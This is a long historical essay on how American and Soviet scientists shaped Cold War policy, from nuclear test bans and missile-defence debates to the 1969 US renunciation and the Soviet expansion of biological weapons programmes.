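Later research supported the optimists. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was about zero. Cavities also proved difficult to make. In 1962 the United States planned one for a 100-ton test at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.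 But nobody could have known this in 1959, so a cautious senator had reasonable grounds for doubt.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

After 1959 the negotiators argued mostly about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union. The United States first asked for about 20 visits. As research reduced the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests, the United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten. In April 1963 it lowered the demand again to seven, but Khrushchev offered only two or three.

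Scientists from both countries tried to close the gap through the Pugwash conferences. These grew out of a 1955 manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The first took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, with 22 participants. People attended as individuals and could try out ideas that their governments had not approved. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed "black boxes", that could record on Soviet territory without foreign staff. The Soviet government took up the idea within months. It hoped that the boxes would replace inspections altogether, but the Western governments refused to give up inspections.

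Both sides had larger objections to a full ban than the gap between seven inspections a year and three. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go on testing. According to an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), the agency concluded in 1965 that three inspections a year would by then catch as much as seven would have in 1963. Better seismology had removed one objection to a full ban, but the Joint Chiefs still opposed it. They replied that a few inspections would make little difference, because nobody would notice the tests that mattered and so nobody would ask to inspect them.

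In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could check for such tests from outside the other's territory, so the text did not mention inspection. The treaty closely resembled the fallback that the Atomic Energy Commission had proposed in 1958. To win the Joint Chiefs' support in the Senate, President John F. Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which confirmed the committee's prediction about weapon development.

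Fallout explains why the governments signed even this limited treaty. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. The chemist Linus Pauling organized a petition against testing that thousands of scientists signed, and researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that settles in bone. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed health, but its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In 1962, after heavy testing by both sides, some scientists warned that iodine-131 in milk might require protective measures.

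These researchers and protesters gave voters a personal reason to care about testing, which the argument about preserving an American lead did not. They also shaped the result, because parents worried about milk could be satisfied by a treaty that moved the explosions underground. Much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded once the treaty came into force. Kennedy had his own reasons for wanting the treaty, including relief at surviving the Cuban missile crisis and a hope of discouraging China from testing.

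### The case against missile defence

By the mid-1960s the army had designed a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson asked his present and former science advisers and the Pentagon's research directors whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work and whether he should build it. They all said no. But the Joint Chiefs and many in Congress wanted a defence, and that September Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a smaller one, Sentinel, meant to stop the few missiles China might have in the 1970s.

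Bethe and Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had served on the Science Advisory Committee, took the argument to the public in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American*. Sentinel's long-range interceptor, Spartan, was meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. Garwin and Bethe explained that a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path when there is no air to slow them, so an attacker could hide a few warheads among many cheap decoys. Air resistance would separate the decoys from the warheads on the way down, but that left only seconds for the short-range interceptor, Sprint, which could protect only a small area. An attacker could also explode a warhead at high altitude to create a cloud of charged particles that would block radar, and the defender's own interceptors might do the same.

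Garwin and Bethe argued that an attacker would see a missile defence years in advance and could counter it at lower cost, though they did not deny that an interceptor could hit a warhead. They expected that even a thin system would grow and that the Soviet Union would build more missiles in response.

Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago helped organize residents against plans to place nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs, and similar protests broke out near Boston and Seattle. In March 1969 Nixon moved the sites away from cities, renamed the system Safeguard and changed its purpose to protecting American missile silos. Critics pointed out that its radars were much easier to destroy than the silos.

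In the spring of 1969 Bethe, Herbert York and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, testified in the Senate against the Safeguard missile defence system. The deputy defense secretary, David Packard, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an independent expert he had consulted. Panofsky then told senators that the two had only talked by chance at an airport, and that he opposed Safeguard. Congress had given supporters of the hydrogen bomb another place to make their case in 1949. Opponents of Safeguard were able to use it the same way largely because enough about the design was public for outsiders to criticize it.

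Experts disagreed about Safeguard, which Teller supported. George Rathjens, a former Pentagon scientist, calculated that a quarter of the American missiles would survive a Soviet attack without any defence. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 per cent, and a professional society of operations researchers later sided with him on the analysis. On 6 August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop spending on Safeguard. The tie defeated the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. Nixon kept his programme, but he could now see that Congress was unlikely to pay for a much larger one.

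### The ABM Treaty and the idea of arms control

American scientists had meanwhile been making the same case to Soviet colleagues, at Pugwash meetings from 1964 and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. The idea was hard to accept because most people think of a defence as harmless. In June 1967 McNamara asked the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit defences, and Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not. Yet in May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The treaty also banned testing space-based defences.

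In the late 1950s, a group of strategists and scientists at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to argue that two enemies could make war less likely without disarming, by agreeing on which weapons to build. They reasoned that if each side was certain it could retaliate after an attack, neither would gain by striking first. If one side defended its cities, the other would be less confident that it could retaliate, which would push it to build more missiles.

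According to Adler, the community created this theory, American leaders adopted it as policy over rival ideas, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Two nuclear powers had never fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience to correct their expectations and depended on abstract models. Adler argues that the two governments could cooperate because they had come to understand the problem in the same way.

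One objection is that cost and parity explain the treaty without the scientists' influence. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of long-range missiles, so it could negotiate as an equal and had less reason to fear that a limit would keep it behind. Missile defence was expensive and worked badly. Both countries were also learning to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target, which made it even cheaper to overwhelm a defence. The two governments might therefore have agreed to limit missile defence to save money, whatever theory they held.

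The fate of those multiple warheads supports the objection. Many of the same scientists wanted to ban them, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging both countries to suspend them. But the Pentagon valued the warheads, and neither government made an offer the other could accept. Verification was part of the difficulty. A satellite can see the large radars that a missile defence needs, which take years to build, but it cannot count the warheads inside a missile. The ABM Treaty and the 1963 test ban both limited activities that each side could check from outside the other's territory.

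Still, cost does not fully explain the agreement. Governments often buy expensive weapons that work badly, and Johnson approved Sentinel after his advisers had told him that the larger system would fail. The high price of defence made a limit attractive once leaders believed that an attacker could always defeat it more cheaply, a view they learned largely from scientists. Parity explains the timing of the negotiations, but Adler's account better explains why the two sides put their strictest limits on defensive weapons, which earlier statesmen would have thought the least dangerous kind. The scientists probably influenced the form of the agreement more than the decision to seek one.

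### Nixon and Reagan

Scientists lost their place in the White House because of the same public dissent that had helped them in the Senate. Besides questioning missile defence, the Science Advisory Committee clashed with Nixon over a supersonic airliner that he wanted the government to finance. Garwin, who was again a member, had led a confidential review that recommended cancelling the project. He testified against it in Congress in 1970, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Nixon's staff saw him as a paid adviser campaigning against the president. Garwin's defenders replied that he had used only public information and had not revealed his confidential advice.

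Nixon abolished the committee and the post of science adviser early in 1973. He presented this as part of a reduction in White House staff, but Rigden says the disputes over missile defence and the airliner finally led him to do it. The committee had also become less useful to presidents as it added members from more fields and became less cohesive. Nixon had not rejected all advice from scientists, since the committee had supported his renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. Eisenhower had created the committee within weeks because he wanted it, and Nixon could abolish it just as easily. Congress restored a science adviser in 1976, but the post never regained its earlier influence.

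President Ronald Reagan made the next large decision on missile defence almost without expert review. On 23 March 1983 he announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Joint Chiefs had discussed defences with him in February, and a few members of the National Security Council staff wrote the announcement in secret. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and the secretary of state learned of it only days before the speech. A panel of scientists working for Keyworth had recently studied the relevant technologies and not recommended such a programme. Teller had met Reagan in September 1982 to promote a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, but historians disagree about how much he influenced the speech.

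Thousands of scientists still criticized the plan afterwards. In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified information, concluded that researchers would need at least another decade just to learn whether laser and particle-beam defences were feasible. By then Congress was cutting Reagan's budget requests for the plan and defending a strict reading of the ABM Treaty, while Soviet scientists were advising their own government not to copy him. The United States did not deploy the shield Reagan had described, and it stayed in the treaty until President George W. Bush withdrew in 2002.

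## Soviet scientists and nuclear restraint, 1958 to 1991

Soviet scientists who wanted to restrain weapons policy had to persuade the leader, because one party directed the government and there was no independent legislature or free press to appeal to. Andrei Sakharov, the hydrogen bomb designer, tried to talk Nikita Khrushchev out of nuclear tests in 1958, 1961 and 1962. He failed each time, but then helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, a group led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov did much better. It helped sustain an 18-month halt to Soviet testing, brought American seismologists to Kazakhstan to monitor the halt, and argued successfully against building a Soviet version of Reagan's missile defence.

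### Sakharov and Khrushchev

Nuclear physicists had high standing in the Soviet Union, partly because communists regarded their own doctrine as a science. In 1954 a commission of atomic experts under the minister Vyacheslav Malyshev estimated that about 100 large hydrogen bombs would produce enough radiation to end human life. According to Kojevnikov's *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity*, this reasoning eventually changed Khrushchev's view of war, and in 1956 he declared that major wars were avoidable. But Khrushchev did not let scientists decide which weapons to test.

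Sakharov's doubts began with fallout. In 1957 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, asked him to write against the American "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb designed to leave less radioactive debris. According to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics, Sakharov calculated that the radioactive carbon from even a one-megaton clean bomb would cause 6,600 deaths worldwide over 8,000 years. Khrushchev, who had just announced a halt to Soviet tests, found the argument useful as long as it embarrassed the Americans, and he personally approved a popular version of the article for readers abroad.

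When the United States and Britain kept testing, Khrushchev ordered his scientists to prepare to resume testing. Sakharov took five proposals to Kurchatov in September 1958. He wanted the government to wait at least a year, redesign the devices awaiting tests so that it could deploy them untested, drop the rule that every weapon needed a test, invest in computers, and develop experiments that would model parts of a weapon without a full explosion. *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023) reprints the page of his memoirs that lists these proposals. The United States later maintained its arsenal by similar methods. Kurchatov broadly agreed and flew to the Crimea, where Khrushchev was on holiday. Khrushchev rejected the proposals, and Sakharov heard that Khrushchev never trusted Kurchatov again. Soviet testing resumed on 30 September and continued until the three-power pause that November.

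On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists in the Kremlin that he would end the pause in nuclear testing. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons and would damage the disarmament talks. He was the only scientist there who openly objected. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a biography from the Sakharov archive, quotes his account of the dinner that followed, at which Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the guests for half an hour or more. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists", Khrushchev told him, adding that he himself would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

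Khrushchev was right that the note was mostly about politics. Sakharov's expertise did not help him predict how Washington would react to new tests. He obeyed the order and led the work on the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. He could still act alone on a technical matter, and he cut the bomb's planned yield of 100 megatons roughly in half to reduce the fallout.

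In 1962, two competing Soviet laboratories had designed almost identical hydrogen bombs. Sakharov thought it pointless to test both and asked Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, to cancel one test. When Slavsky refused, Sakharov offered Yevgeny Zababakhin, the head of the rival laboratory, to give up his own laboratory's test. The rival bomb worked on 25 September but was heavier, so Sakharov's design could have won the contest without being tested. Officials scheduled the second test anyway. Sakharov telephoned Khrushchev, who did not stop it, and Slavsky secretly moved the test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov could reach the country's leader directly, and the country would have lost almost nothing by cancelling the test, but a minister who wanted it still defeated him.

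The next spring Sakharov's colleague Viktor Adamskii suggested banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Such a ban would end most of the fallout without requiring inspectors. In *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii recalls that worry about fallout led him and others at the laboratory to press the idea on the government. He wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev, and Sakharov used his connections to get it to the leadership quickly. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed such a treaty.

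AIP probably overstates Sakharov's part when it credits him with finally convincing the Soviet leadership. The American government had considered this kind of ban since 1958, and Khrushchev had already rejected the idea when Eisenhower proposed it. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the treaty let them keep testing underground. Sakharov and Adamskii may have led the Soviets to make their offer sooner, and they gave Khrushchev a way to accept a limit without admitting inspectors.

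Sakharov also had no permitted way to take his objections outside the government after officials rejected them. Secrecy prevented him from discussing his work even with his father, who was a physicist, and the government would not let him attend the Pugwash meetings of Soviet and Western scientists. When he circulated a political essay in 1968, the authorities removed him from secret work. He later spent almost seven years in internal exile in Gorky for denouncing the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

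### How Velikhov's group reached Gorbachev

Velikhov worked on nuclear fusion and high-powered lasers and was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader from 1982 to 1984, brought Velikhov into working groups of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body. Velikhov says in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* that he spoke to Sergei Akhromeyev, an army officer who later became chief of the general staff, and that they obtained a moratorium on anti-satellite tests in August 1983.

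After Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists. Sagdeev, the physicist Sergei Kapitsa and the military historian Andrei Kokoshin were his deputies. They wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, a small organization founded by Manhattan Project veterans, to ask whether American scientists still opposed missile defence. The federation replied that it did, and its chairman, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, went to Moscow that November. Richard Garwin, an American critic of missile defence, explained the weaknesses in the American designs to the Soviet group.

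In December 1984 the party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a younger member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev became general secretary three months later. Velikhov became a close adviser to him after the trip, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

Gorbachev needed such an adviser more than Khrushchev did. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, points out that Stalin, Khrushchev and Brezhnev had all been patrons of the arms industry and knew its work in detail. Gorbachev had run an agricultural region. Even after he joined the Politburo, the general secretary and the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, kept the details of nuclear weapons to themselves. Gorbachev therefore came to power knowing little about these weapons, and Velikhov could offer him technical advice that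 did not come from the people who built them.

The foreign scientists also helped Soviet reformers show foreign support for their proposals. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that he knew the reformers were using him for this purpose. His title may have helped, since it made him sound like the spokesman of all American scientists.

### The testing moratorium and the stations near Semipalatinsk

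Gorbachev announced on 30 July 1985 that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, suggest that it was partly modelled on Khrushchev's 1958 halt, and that the American nuclear freeze movement had persuaded Gorbachev there was an opening for talks. Velikhov's influence is easier to trace in the events after the announcement than in the decision itself.

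The Reagan administration refused to join the halt in testing. Officials said the Soviet Union had just finished equipping its forces with new warheads, while the United States still needed tests for its new missiles and for Edward Teller's X-ray laser. They also said nobody could verify the halt, and hinted that the Soviet Union was cheating with small explosions.

Velikhov met von Hippel in Copenhagen that October and suggested that a private group could verify the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. Three candidates came to a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. An international association of parliamentarians would take part only if the United States joined the halt, and the Reagan administration was unlikely to let the US Geological Survey participate. The third candidate was the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Its physicist Thomas Cochran proposed jointly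 run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov signed an agreement after a weekend of consultations, and the council quickly raised $1 million from American foundations. Its seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and set up their first instruments about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

The seismologists chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than those usual in earthquake research. Opponents of a test ban had argued that the Soviet Union could hide a nuclear test by waiting for an earthquake before exploding the bomb. Von Hippel used a 1979 recording from Norway to show Gorbachev that higher frequencies could reveal such an explosion. Between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, a distant earthquake hid the signal from a half-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk. Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the earthquake was much weaker and the explosion was clearly visible.

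In the Politburo, hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear sites when the United States had offered nothing in return. After the meeting, Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov told von Hippel that he had answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story makes Velikhov sound bolder than he was, because he had sought government approval before he signed. But he won because he had moved faster than his opponents. To stop the project, the Politburo would now have had to expel the Americans in front of the world's press, which would have revived the charge of cheating.

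Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times but allowed testing to resume in February 1987 because the United States had still not joined. The moratorium therefore restrained the Soviet Union for only 18 months. The stations had a longer-lasting effect in Washington, where they strengthened the case for a test ban. Congress forced a halt to American tests in October 1992, and the United States has not tested since.

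Velikhov later opened other secret sites. In 1987 he took American congressmen to a radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the ABM Treaty, and the next year the government offered to dismantle it. Officials at first refused his request to show Americans the laser station at Sary Shagan, which the Pentagon had presented as part of a Soviet missile shield. He got permission in 1989, and the visitors found a 20-kilowatt laser and some much weaker ones, at a time when the United States was testing a laser of about a megawatt.

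### The answer to Reagan's missile defence

Soviet engineers had their own missile defence plans. In the late 1960s one institute proposed shooting down warheads with lasers or particle beams, and in the early 1980s a senior figure in the missile industry wanted to put interceptors in orbit. Velikhov led a critical review of the laser proposals in 1983. The following year Sagdeev and Kokoshin recommended an "asymmetric response", in which the Soviet Union would use countermeasures to defeat an American shield instead of building its own. They argued that this would work better and cost far less.

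Gorbachev sided with the scientists. In September 1985 he told *Time* magazine that missile defence was "sheer fantasy", and von Hippel reports that the government phased out most of the Soviet programmes over the next two years. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, credited Soviet scientists with persuading the leadership, but he was judging his own work. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, however, concluded from official documents that the Soviet Union never had a single view of Reagan's programme and that policy came out of bargaining among the military, the defence industry and the political leaders (Podvig, 2013).

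A harder question was whether to make arms cuts depend on American restraint in missile defence. The Soviet Union insisted on this link until 1987, and the summit between Gorbachev and Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986 failed because of it. Two months later Gorbachev let Sakharov return to Moscow. At a forum that Velikhov organized in February 1987, Sakharov argued that the government should drop the link and accept the cuts. He said Reagan's missile defence would fail because of its cost and technical flaws.

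Soviet newspapers reported Sakharov's speech but omitted his main points, as he complained in *Of Arms and Reforms*. Gorbachev could still learn them from the KGB, which had bugged Sakharov's flat. Three days before the speech, Sakharov told von Hippel and another American there what he planned to say, and the KGB sent Gorbachev a transcript of parts of the conversation. Someone, perhaps Gorbachev, underlined passages about the balance of forces. That month Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev also urged him to drop the link. Gorbachev did so, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty that eliminated 2,611 land-based missiles.

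Sakharov's speech was probably not decisive, since others were giving the same advice. Still, Khrushchev had humiliated him in 1961 for advising on diplomacy, whereas in 1987 Sakharov gave such advice in public and the government adopted the same position within months.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) concludes that Reagan's programme complicated the arms talks and was not decisive in advancing them. Podvig finds that the documents do not support the view, held by many Americans, that the programme itself forced the Soviet Union to make concessions.

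### What changed after 1989

Evangelista based his paradox about centralized states on two issues, nuclear testing and missile defence. Until 1989 advocates of disarmament had to work around censorship and secrecy, but Gorbachev could turn their proposals into policy. Then elections and a freer press gave them many more places to speak. Sakharov, for example, spent his last months as an elected member of parliament. But Gorbachev's agreement was no longer enough to make a proposal policy. Advocates now needed a coalition, as their American colleagues always had, and Evangelista found that they became less effective as the political system opened up.

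Evangelista compared the same country and the same issues a few years apart, so differences in national culture cannot explain the result. But the Soviet state was collapsing as it opened up. A government that cannot collect taxes or control its republics will carry out less of anyone's advice, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of that weakness from the effect of openness.

Some of the largest limits on nuclear weapons also came in these years. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush ordered the elimination of most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Leaders could still make such decisions from the top, so these cases do not directly contradict Evangelista's argument.

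At a workshop in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that the Soviet Union could dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium in this way, the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The plan did not need a powerful leader to impose it, because it earned money for the ministry that had to carry it out.

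### The argument from economic decline

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) offers an explanation that emphasizes Soviet economic weakness and gives scientists a much smaller role. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply from the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, so the Soviet Union fell roughly another 10 per cent behind. The Soviet economy had never exceeded 57 per cent of the size of the American one, even by CIA estimates that probably overstated it. Most of the world's other rich countries were American allies.

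Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic pressure narrows a leader's choices. The fewer policies he can afford, the less it matters which adviser proposes the one he picks, because another adviser would more likely have proposed something similar. They see the new ideas in Moscow as largely a product of decline. Their evidence comes from Soviet hardliners, who faced the same economic pressure but resisted the new thinking. If hardliners also accepted a retreat, the reformers' ideas cannot have been its main cause.

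The withdrawal of Soviet forces from Eastern Europe fits their account well. In September 1988 von Hippel and other Americans proposed that the Soviet Union begin by pulling out 1,000 tanks. Three months later Gorbachev announced a cut of 5,000 tanks and 50,000 troops. Akhromeyev, the top Soviet military officer, had agreed that the country needed bold steps. Gorbachev's cut went well beyond the Americans' proposal and came in the area where cuts would save the most money.

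Economic decline also helps explain why Gorbachev was receptive at all, which Evangelista largely takes for granted. Khrushchev governed after a decade of rapid growth and could tell Sakharov that the country would negotiate only from strength. But growth had already slowed severely under Brezhnev, who kept building weapons. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that a slowdown looks temporary at first, and that each further year was new evidence that the problem was permanent.

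The Soviet choice of cheap countermeasures to Reagan's missile defence is consistent with both the economic explanation and the one that credits scientists. A government short of money had good reason to prefer countermeasures, whoever recommended them. But the scientists assured the leadership that countermeasures would work, and without that assurance it might have paid for a missile shield it could not afford.

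Velikhov's network and the advice reaching Gorbachev in the winter of 1986–87 explain the seismic stations and the February 1987 decision to stop linking arms cuts to missile defence better than economic decline does. Economic decline cannot explain the stations, which saved the government almost nothing and were opposed by hardliners who lived with the same failing economy. Nor did the economy change suddenly in a way that would explain the timing of the February decision. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain the Soviet Union's overall retreat, not single decisions like these.

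## Biological weapons in the United States and the Soviet Union, 1969 to 1992

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Within about two years the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, and continued the work for two decades after signing a treaty that banned it. Scientists had access to the leadership in both countries. Nixon's science advisers told him to stop, while the Soviet Union's most influential biologist used his position to ask for new weapons.

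### The American review of 1969

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and pioneer of molecular biology, spent the summer of 1963 at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and came to believe that germ weapons were against the national interest. He joined other scientists in petitioning for a review of government policy (Wade, 1994, *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*). Their campaign gained force in 1968, after nerve gas leaked during army testing in Utah and killed 6,000 sheep.

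Defense Secretary Melvin Laird prompted the review. On 30 April 1969 he warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that criticism was likely to grow and asked for an immediate study. Kissinger ordered one four weeks later, according to documents in Wampler's (2001) *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*.

Meselson knew Kissinger from Harvard and sent him studies arguing that biological weapons were risky and of little military use. The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* includes Meselson's September 1969 paper on the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons. The United States had signed the treaty but not ratified it.

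The case against biological weapons rested on the United States' nuclear arsenal. Commanders could not rely on germs in battle, because they take days to act and go where the wind carries them. The United States did not need them as a deterrent either, because it could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire. But a poorer country might want a cheap weapon that could threaten cities, and it would learn how to make one from American research.

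Later evidence from the Soviet Union supports the worry that knowledge would spread, though the Soviet Union was not a poor state. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme. The Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets, and Soviet designers apparently copied them.

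In the summer of 1969, the President's Science Advisory Committee reached the same conclusion as Meselson and recommended that the United States renounce all offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stockpile. Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now Nixon's science adviser, pressed these findings on Kissinger in October. He wanted a well-publicized announcement because he thought confused policy had left the public with a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity".

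Laird also wanted to limit the programme to defensive research and protection against technical surprise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were more reluctant to give up an offensive capability. Nixon sided with Laird and the scientists on 25 November. He renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, ordered the Pentagon to plan the disposal of its stocks, and backed a British proposal for a treaty.

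Nixon's order did not mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of another bacterial toxin, which makes people ill but usually does not kill them. The Joint Chiefs considered only the second toxin worth further research. Members of Congress noticed the omission, Meselson wrote a paper on toxins in January 1970, and Nixon gave up toxins in February.

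### What the American scientists changed

Wade gives Nixon and Meselson more credit than almost anyone else for American restraint. The documents suggest that Meselson played a smaller role, because Laird had his own reasons for wanting a review and his position was close to the scientists'. Nixon also expected to gain politically. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have made the decision. Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned it in his memoirs, so it is hard to tell which argument persuaded them.

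Meselson had campaigned against both biological and chemical weapons, and Nixon considered both in the same review. But the armed forces valued chemical weapons more, and Nixon kept that stockpile, promising only not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first. The scientists therefore got most of what they wanted on biological weapons, which mattered less to the military, but far less on chemical weapons.

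Biological weapons still had some value. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American programme, points out that Nixon ended it just when 25 years of work had succeeded. A government could easily have kept a small stockpile as insurance, or given up lethal agents and kept the incapacitating ones. Both were options in the government's policy review. The scientists probably made the renunciation broader than it would otherwise have been. They also gave Nixon technical grounds for believing he could act without waiting for the Soviet Union.

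The limit lasted, with one known breach. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had ignored the president's order and secretly kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. The committee had the power to demand documents, and the Soviet Union had no equivalent body.

### A treaty without inspectors

Arms talks had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together before Britain proposed a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union resisted the proposal until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

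The convention included no inspections. Leitenberg says the two superpowers removed on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft, though historians disagree about how much inspection Britain had proposed. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The convention allows members to keep dangerous organisms for protective and other peaceful purposes, and a laboratory that tests a vaccine needs the germ the vaccine is meant to stop. The same fermenters can grow bacteria for medicine or for bombs, and a satellite photograph would not show which purpose a plant was serving.

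The United States could accept these gaps because it had already decided that it was safer without biological weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In the hydrogen bomb debate of 1949, the government had refused to forgo the bomb because the Soviet Union might build one anyway. In 1972, it could give up biological weapons without relying on Soviet compliance because nuclear weapons already provided a deterrent.

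### Ovchinnikov and the Soviet decision

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, but by the late 1960s it was making little progress. One reason was Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories of heredity were supported by Stalin and then Khrushchev. Until 1964 the state suppressed ordinary genetics, and a generation of biologists never learned it. Igor Domaradskij, who worked in the later programme, said the military command had considered closing the earlier one.

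Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist with many contacts in the West, could see how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. He joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36. By the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he also advised the commission that oversaw the arms industry. A former student said he had impressed Leonid Brezhnev with his imagination and knowledge.

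Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, says Ovchinnikov and his allies rescued their science by "playing the military card". In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed the new biotechnology to develop weapons. The new methods let scientists move genes between organisms, which could in principle make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics. Ovchinnikov was following the example of a physicist who had earlier appealed to Stalin for a nuclear programme. He is credited with saying that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

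Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military's biological programme. Smirnov faced officers who thought that biological weapons had achieved little and that a growing nuclear arsenal made them unnecessary. American scientists had made a similar argument to Nixon, but Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet scientist, helped Smirnov answer it by promising that genetics would produce far better weapons and warning that the Americans might get them first.

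Few people could challenge that warning. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left most of them to the defence ministry. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for their projects. Scientists in the secret laboratories had to attend briefings where the KGB, the security police, told them that the United States was still developing germ weapons. When Soviet officials visited the former American facilities in August 1972, the health minister complained that the tour had been superficial.

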